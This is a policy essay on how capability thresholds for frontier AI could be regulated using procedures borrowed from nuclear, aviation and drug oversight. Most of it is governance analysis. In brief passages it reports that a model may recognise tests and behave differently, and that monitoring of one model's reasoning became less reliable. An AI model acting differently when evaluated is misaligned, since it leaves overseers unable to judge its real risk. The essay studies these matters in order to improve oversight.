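A more basic problem for capability thresholds is that the test treats failures as random. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the certified range, but a biological-weapons threshold exists because some people will search for the one request that works. Levy and Perl's proposal is therefore more persuasive about who should choose the number than about how to check it.

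The government would also struggle to choose that number by copying other industries, which is how most regulators seem to have chosen theirs. Koessler and colleagues cite two criteria for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British criterion for transporting dangerous substances sets the unacceptable yearly probability at one in 10,000, while a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels sets it at one in a billion. The example criterion from Buhl and colleagues, one in 10 million, is between the two. The 100,000-fold gap can't be explained by engineering, which is a good reason for an elected government to make the choice.

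### Stopping at disclosure

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, makes the fullest case against approval in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). He thinks safety tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are so broad, models have so many uses, and the technology moves so fast. Nuclear inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in seconds. Bank supervisors have leverage because banks need charters and deposit insurance, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents, and show them confidentially to a government body.

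Several American think tanks add other objections:

- AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers with full access can't predict their models' failures, a government certificate would create a false sense of security. The cost of getting one would also favour large companies over start-ups.
- The Cato Institute expects officials to use approval to punish companies they dislike, and cites the export controls used against Anthropic in June 2026.
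- The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) prefers joint testing by government and industry, and worries that approval would damage that cooperation.
- Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for collecting information first, so that later rules can address risks that people have actually seen.

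Recent events support Cato's worry. But officials acted against Anthropic without an approval law, and a law with published criteria and a right of appeal might have restrained them. AEI's argument also weakens the case for disclosure, because if developers can't predict how their models will fail, what they disclose will be unreliable too. Koonin argues convincingly that no single country can control AI development worldwide, but the NRC can make American reactors safer without any power over foreign ones. Koonin also sees merit in letting the government body require safeguards before a problem becomes a public crisis, which goes further than disclosure.

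Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory government vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton accepts that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical in August 2026, but points out that dangerous capabilities already existed, especially in cybersecurity. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the first accident is likely to be small, but much riskier when it could be large.

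### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most concern weapons, arms races and international agreements. A small, recent group, which Hatz calls "quite optimistic", covers domestic safety regulation. Recommendations in this group include risk thresholds set in advance, a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise, and oversight from development through to use. One proposal is to make operators liable for catastrophic accidents, as nuclear law often does. Another is for developers to decide in advance which events they must report.

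The review is weak evidence that these ideas would work. Hatz included only works that use the nuclear case to offer insights about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. People who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write a paper that qualified. The optimistic group also treats nuclear regulation as a proven framework, although there is little evidence, even for reactors, that particular procedures prevent accidents.

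Hatz's main conclusion is more modest and better supported. An analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive. For example, many authors compare AI with nuclear power to explain why inspections that rely on counting uranium would be hard to adapt to software.

### Whether a test score tracks real harm

Engineers can learn what pressure a vessel will bear by loading steel until it breaks. In the reactor example, the instrument errors came to about 1 percent of the reading. A model's score on a biology test is a much weaker guide to the chance of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what other obstacles they face.

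Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release. This makes it harder for a company to steer the answer, but the errors still build up. Suppose that there are five stages and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they combine much as the instrument errors did, but as multiples:

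3^√5 ≈ 12

The overall estimate could be 12 times too high or too low. If all five experts erred in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

The score itself involves judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 55 of 100 tasks, refuses 15 and fails 30, it scores 70 by OpenAI's method but 55 if refusals count as failures. Only the first score would cross a threshold of 60. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but no rule required it. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a list of such choices, so that developers have to reveal how they made each one.

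Companies also differ in what they measure risk against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises their inconsistent use of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes every model already on sale, a limit on marginal risk can fail to cap the total. Suppose the limit allows each new model to add up to one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack. Ten releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by nine points.

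Experiments could settle part of this debate. Researchers could give novices models with different scores and see how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If the scores predicted success across many models, sceptics would have good reason to take capability thresholds more seriously. If models with the same score helped people by very different amounts, a regulator would be wrong to rely on that score.

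A low score is also weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less reliable, which makes this harder to check.

### Whether AI has an operating history

In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether AI could have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They say drug regulators know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-tested ways to measure the damage. Researchers can also combine the records of thousands of patients because everyone took the same molecule. But AI developers and their customers keep modifying models, so data on one version may not apply to the next.

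*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that older industries improved by learning from accidents, which is impossible if the first serious accident is irreversible. But reactors differ less from AI than this suggests, because no industry has operated long enough to confirm a limit of one disaster in 10 million years from experience alone. Engineers instead estimate the risk of disaster from smaller failures, such as leaks and broken pumps, that happen often enough to count.

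AI therefore needs a record of its smaller failures, such as the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sorting them will be difficult because, as *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out, AI harms often cross categories, as when a cyberattack disables a laboratory's biosafety controls. California will start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in 2027. Risk estimates would deserve more trust if the failures of one generation of models turned out to predict those of the next, and less if each generation failed in new ways.

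The Reason Foundation, which supports disclosure, accepts that legislators may turn to stricter measures if California's reports become routine paperwork.

### Whether review can keep pace

The NRC allows 12 months to review a licence amendment, and Britain's offshore regulator works to a 180-day timetable. AI developers may release several models in that time. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour approval and take the FAA, the FDA and the NRC as models, but warn that US administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

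The US government has shown that it can decide quickly. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 and had cleared a broad launch by July 8, 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. But because the government's criteria are unpublished, the fast decision could reflect either a careful review or a cursory one.

A regulator could save time by examining a developer's plans while a model is being trained, which Belfield noted in 2024 took months for the most capable models. It could also review companies instead of models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends. This would require fewer decisions and avoid arguments over when a modified model counts as a new one, though a sound company can still release a dangerous model.

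Another option is to approve a model quickly on condition that the developer tests it further afterwards. The FDA's experience with this is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

The objection that review is too slow would be fairly easy to test. A regulator could give teams of reviewers the same safety cases, containing known faults, and allow some teams two weeks and others six months. If the teams given two weeks found nearly as many faults, the objection would be much weaker.

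### Whether a regulator can find enough experts

US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI regulator will have far fewer staff, but it would also have far fewer companies to examine. The EU's drafters wanted 100 staff, which would be roughly 7 to 20 people for each developer they expected to cover.

Lack of knowledge is probably a bigger obstacle than numbers. Developers are reluctant to share details of their models and may not write down all their internal testing. Experts can also test for the wrong thing. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.

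Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval may be possible. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide, and if only a few companies can afford it, a regulator can keep track of them. Approval would also give those companies a reason to test more thoroughly, because they would need the regulator's trust again for their next model. Some writers Hatz reviewed would divide the work, with private auditors checking a company's management and security and public experts testing the models.

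The best evidence on whether government approval adds anything would be how often government testers find dangerous abilities that the developer missed. If they often did, approval would clearly be useful, but if they rarely did, either the developers were thorough or the testers were not good enough. A government could find out which by checking whether its testers can find a dangerous ability that the developer already knows about.

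## Which features carry over: one AI threshold taken through each procedure

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. One of its capability thresholds covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate science or engineering degree.

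At this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and security controls. It also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

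California's law may not apply directly to this text, because Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate document. OpenAI also has two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework* for compliance with California and EU law and the older *Preparedness Framework* for the company's own approach. A regulator would first have to determine which document it was reviewing.

### A written derivation from harm to limit

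A derivation of Anthropic's threshold would start from how many attacks society will tolerate and work out how much help counts as "significant". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes part of this process. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. None of the three companies' frameworks gives a maximum acceptable probability of an attack.

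Without that figure, the wording "significantly help" can cover very different levels of danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 revision, similarly objected that the framework's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

An invented calculation shows what a full derivation would demand. Suppose that 20 novices a year try to make a weapon with a model's help, and that society will tolerate one success in 1,000 years. The highest acceptable chance of success per attempt is then

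0.001 ÷ 20 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

To show with 95 percent confidence that the true chance is lower, researchers would need about 60,000 novices to try an equivalent task and all fail. No developer will run that trial, so developers would have to estimate the chance from smaller tests and assumptions, and the regulator would have to judge those assumptions.

The derivation is still worth writing down, because it helps a reviewer find missing steps. The NRC and the nuclear industry could argue precisely about instrument margins because each could see how the other got its number. But a number at the end of a derivation can also make people stop looking for what was missed. The Davis-Besse risk estimate is a warning of this, since it left out the corrosion that was eating through the reactor head.

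The derivation should also fix the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases from each looking harmless. But Google DeepMind can also consider other companies' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the baseline can still shift at that stage. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

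The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to justify their tiers, and California requires large developers to explain how they set thresholds, but neither requires a calculation. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone supplying the missing figure would first have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty.

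### Approving the method and letting the developer calculate

The NRC lets reactor operators calculate some fuel limits themselves, using methods it has approved. In the AI version, a regulator would approve a set of biology tests, the scoring rules, and the effort testers must put into drawing out a model's abilities. The developer would then test each new model and send in the result without waiting for a reply. This would suit an industry that releases models every few months.

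A threshold works only if two competent teams using the same method get nearly the same score. If one scored a model at 52 and the other at 68, a threshold of 60 would mean little, whoever had approved the method. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research centre GovAI, found that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

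In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each of them. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for tests that serve as proxies for risk, but its conclusion also depends on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A regulator could approve OpenAI's tests, but it could hardly approve that judgment.

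*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift. That would be a sensible first step, because a regulator can't choose between methods until it can compare their results. No current law requires a regulator to approve the method a developer uses to evaluate uplift.

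Even an approved method can contain a bad assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance, and nobody had good evidence for it. If a regulator approved one biology test for every developer, any mistake in it would affect them all.

### Sorting changes by whether they need consent

Developers have revised their thresholds often enough to show what change control would have to handle. Most of the Anthropic entries below come from the changelog in its policy and a public page of updates, Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI later dropped it, and in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's reason and calls the argument unpersuasive. Google DeepMind (2025) explains its own changes.

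| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic | Dropped a sixfold safety buffer and lengthened the test interval from three months to six | Nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence, and frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
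| April 2025 | OpenAI | Removed persuasion | It did not fit the company's definition of severe harm |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpened the definitions of its critical levels | To pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry | If one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace |
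| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower "tracked" levels | To cover significant risks below the critical levels |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | Specified that its threshold for automated AI research is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing | The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

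Some of these changes made the frameworks stricter, and several of the reasons for the others are good. With its 2024 revision, Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal, and then loosened both requirements. The delay was trivial, and a buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection. But an American reactor operator that missed a test required by its technical specifications would need the NRC's approval before it could double the interval between tests.

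A regulator could require consent for any change that might let a model that had crossed the old threshold fall below the new one, and require developers only to report other changes. Under this rule, a developer would only have to report adding the tracked levels, but would need consent to remove persuasion and probably to make the July 2026 change. The stated reason for the May 2026 change is too brief to show whether it would need consent, so the regulator would have to compare the old and new texts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the May change.

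The same rule should cover the safeguards that a threshold triggers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It wanted fewer false alarms, and it still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since most people who ask about biology are harmless. Under a rule like 10 CFR 50.59, Anthropic would have had to record why the change did not increase risk more than minimally, or ask the regulator first if it could not show this.

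Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningfully greater abilities and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This resembles the American nuclear rule and has the same weakness: the company judges its own changes. In aviation, Boeing decided that its expansion of MCAS did not require a new safety assessment. A regulator would need to sample the decisions not to reassess as well as read the reassessments.

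The strongest objection to requiring consent is delay. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one a month. If consent took six months, a developer might leave a bad threshold in place to avoid the paperwork. The sorting question reduces this problem, because stricter thresholds could take effect immediately. The EU and California currently require developers to report or publish changes afterwards, and neither requires consent.

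### Extra conditions for new abilities

An AI regulator could write conditions like the FAA's special conditions if a developer connected a model to laboratory equipment that could run experiments without a person. A threshold based on the model helping people with a science degree would not fit that case well, because a person might hardly be involved. OpenAI already has a higher tier for a model that can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat when connected to equipment.

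A deployment can also be novel because of who may use the model. GovAI found that developers have mostly evaluated models for ordinary public release, and less consistently for other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users. A trusted biologist may get answers that the classifiers would block for everyone else, so the usual test results don't show what that person can do with the model.

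In aviation, a special condition must restore the level of safety that the existing rules intended, but AI has no equivalent of Part 25 to define that level. Without one, a regulator writing conditions would be setting the standard case by case, and the first developer to apply would help set it for the others.

A duty to tell the regulator about a new ability or form of access before using it would be easier to adopt. Boeing's early notice about the 787's lithium-ion batteries gave the FAA years to consider them, though the agency still missed the flaw. The European Commission's power to request safeguards responds to known problems and doesn't provide a procedure for new ones.

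### Independent verification

Anthropic argues for safety at this threshold partly on the grounds that its classifiers block dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company reported in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges involving contractors. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict.

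An outsider could have found this gap without knowing how to measure biological risk. Each month, a verifier could send, through every route into the model, a harmless request that the classifier is supposed to block, much as an inspector starts a fire pump to see whether it runs. At about 12 million exchanges a month, this check might have limited the gap to a tenth of its actual size.

The check would have worked only if the contractors' route had been on the verifier's list. Offshore verification in Britain has the same weakness. The verifier therefore needs to start from the hazard and work out which routes lead to it. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the failure, and regulators should want to encourage such admissions.

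Checking the capability score is harder, for the same reasons that approving a method is hard. A second team can repeat the developer's test and catch mistakes in how it was run, but if the test is a poor measure of danger, both teams will get the same misleading result.

AI companies promise less verification in their current frameworks than it may appear. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing the biological threshold does not trigger one, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,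 a review of that company's framework, welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the company still relied on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

EU law goes further by giving external evaluators a role in assessing systemic risk, and the AI Office is working out who should qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the Office's proposal, which would score evaluators on their expertise and on their financial and managerial independence from the developer. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. The Code also requires someone inside the company to be responsible for "risk assurance", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This role is useful, but it doesn't provide independent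 verification because the person holding it works for the company.

### A duty to stop and report

A developer may cross a capability threshold if it has the right safeguards, so the AI equivalent of a reactor's compulsory shutdown would be to report the crossing and delay any wider release until someone had checked those safeguards.

Pressure gauges make it fairly clear when a reactor has passed its limit, but a developer may never know exactly when a model began to offer significant help. Companies have found a reasonable way around this. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did so publicly when it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cyberattacks. A legal duty could use the same trigger, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. At Davis-Besse,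 NRC staff failed to keep that burden on the operator.

Models may meet this trigger often as they improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

Voluntary promises to stop have become weaker in at least one case. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have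 strong safety measures, although it says it may pause in others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still rules out deploying a model at its "high" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "critical" level it also requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic's reason is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. This is a better argument against relying on promises than against stopping. A law that bound every developer in a large market would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, though not the part that comes from developers outside it. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is adequate.

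A duty to stop also gives developers a reason not to look for bad results. TEPCO kept its most alarming tsunami estimate from the regulator for about three years. The duty should come with compulsory tests, so that developers can't avoid bad results by not testing. At present, EU signatories may proceed only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but crossing a threshold need not count as one.

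A developer can easily stop a model that runs on its own servers, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed. Stopping a model is close to impossible once its weights are public, so the check on such models has to come before release.

### Review at fixed intervals

British offshore operators review their safety cases every five years. AI developers already conduct reviews much more often. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. The EU and California both require developers to review their frameworks yearly.

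The right interval between tests depends on how fast the models improve. Suppose that a regulator accepts a limit of 60 on a biology test (all the figures here are invented). The score can be wrong by 6 points, ability rises by 4 points a month, and the developer tests every 3 months. A model could therefore gain 12 points before anyone tests it again, and the developer should act when the score reaches

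60 − 6 − (4 × 3) = 60 − 6 − 12 = 42

A model that scores 42 might really be at 48, and three months later it could be at 60. The square-root method that reactor engineers use for independent errors would be wrong here because the growth is a trend in one direction. The developer has to subtract all of it.

| Time between tests | Allowance for growth | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 50 |
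| 3 months | 12 | 42 |
| 6 months | 24 | 30 |

If Anthropic's 2024 change from testing every three months to every six applied to this test, the developer would have to start acting at 30 instead of 42. Less frequent testing is acceptable if the margin grows with it, but Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in the same revision. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the example. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it can test more often if progress speeds up.

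The growth rate is the weakest of the three figures. If ability rose by 7 points a month, a model that passed with a score of 41 could be at 41 + 6 + 21 = 68 by the next test. Ability may also jump suddenly with a new model, so developers should test each major release in addition to running the scheduled tests.

The rule can fail more seriously even if every figure is right. Suppose the test consists of written questions, and experts chose the limit of 60 when models could only answer in text. The developer then lets the model watch a novice work through a camera and correct mistakes. The model still scores 38 because its written answers haven't improved, but it now gives novices as much practical help as the experts had expected at 60. The rule requires no action because the score is 4 points below the action score, even though the model has already reached the level of danger that the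 limit was supposed to prevent. Lowering the action score to 36 would catch this model but miss the next one, because the margin covers errors in measuring the score, not changes in how much danger a given score represents.

Studies of novices doing practical work can show whether this is happening. GovAI lists one from February 2026 that measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices in biology. A regulator would need such studies regularly, since a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

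### A reserve power to impose a limit

A regulator with this power could set a stricter threshold for one developer or restrict a model when the developer's argument was unsatisfactory. Without this power, every other feature ultimately depends on the developer's agreement. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. At least one large developer therefore accepts that willingness may not be enough.

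Regulators do not always use the powers they have, as the NRC showed at Davis-Besse. The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production is more encouraging, because it put pressure on Boeing without stopping production. An official whose only options are to do nothing or close a plant will probably wait too long.

The AI version could restrict a model's biological abilities to vetted users, or limit how many people have access, until the developer answers a specific objection. The regulator should have to give written reasons and allow an appeal. It should have to prove only that the developer has failed to show that the model is safe enough, not that the model is dangerous.

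This assumes a regulator that understands the evidence and that officials can't easily use against companies they dislike, and neither condition is guaranteed. The European Commission has part of such a power. US export controls have the force of such a power but few of its protections.

### Sorting the features

For most of the features, a regulator could apply one part to AI today, but the other part depends on better tests.

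| Feature | Usable now | Needs better measurement first | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written derivation | An argument in words, with a fixed baseline and the share of novices it covers | A threshold calculated from a tolerable risk | |
| Approved method | A standard reporting format | Approved tests whose results the developer calculates alone | |
| Sorting of changes | Consent for changes that could put a model back below a threshold | Exemptions for "minimal" increases in risk | |
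| New abilities | Early notice to the regulator | | Special conditions that match the safety level of existing rules |
| Independent verification | Checks that safeguards are on and hard to get round | Certification that a model is below a threshold | |
| Stop and report | A hold when the developer cannot rule out a crossing | An automatic stop at a particular score | Recall of a model whose weights are public |
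| Fixed review | Tests every few months and at each major release | A calculated safety margin | Reviews every five years |
| Reserve power | Temporary limits on access, with reasons and an appeal | Permanent numerical limits set by the regulator | |

Special conditions could move out of the last column if governments wrote general safety rules for AI, because a regulator would then have a standard to match. The items in the third column depend on separate teams getting similar scores for the same model, and on those scores predicting how much real help people get. If only the first were true, regulators could enforce a threshold consistently without knowing whether it protected anyone.
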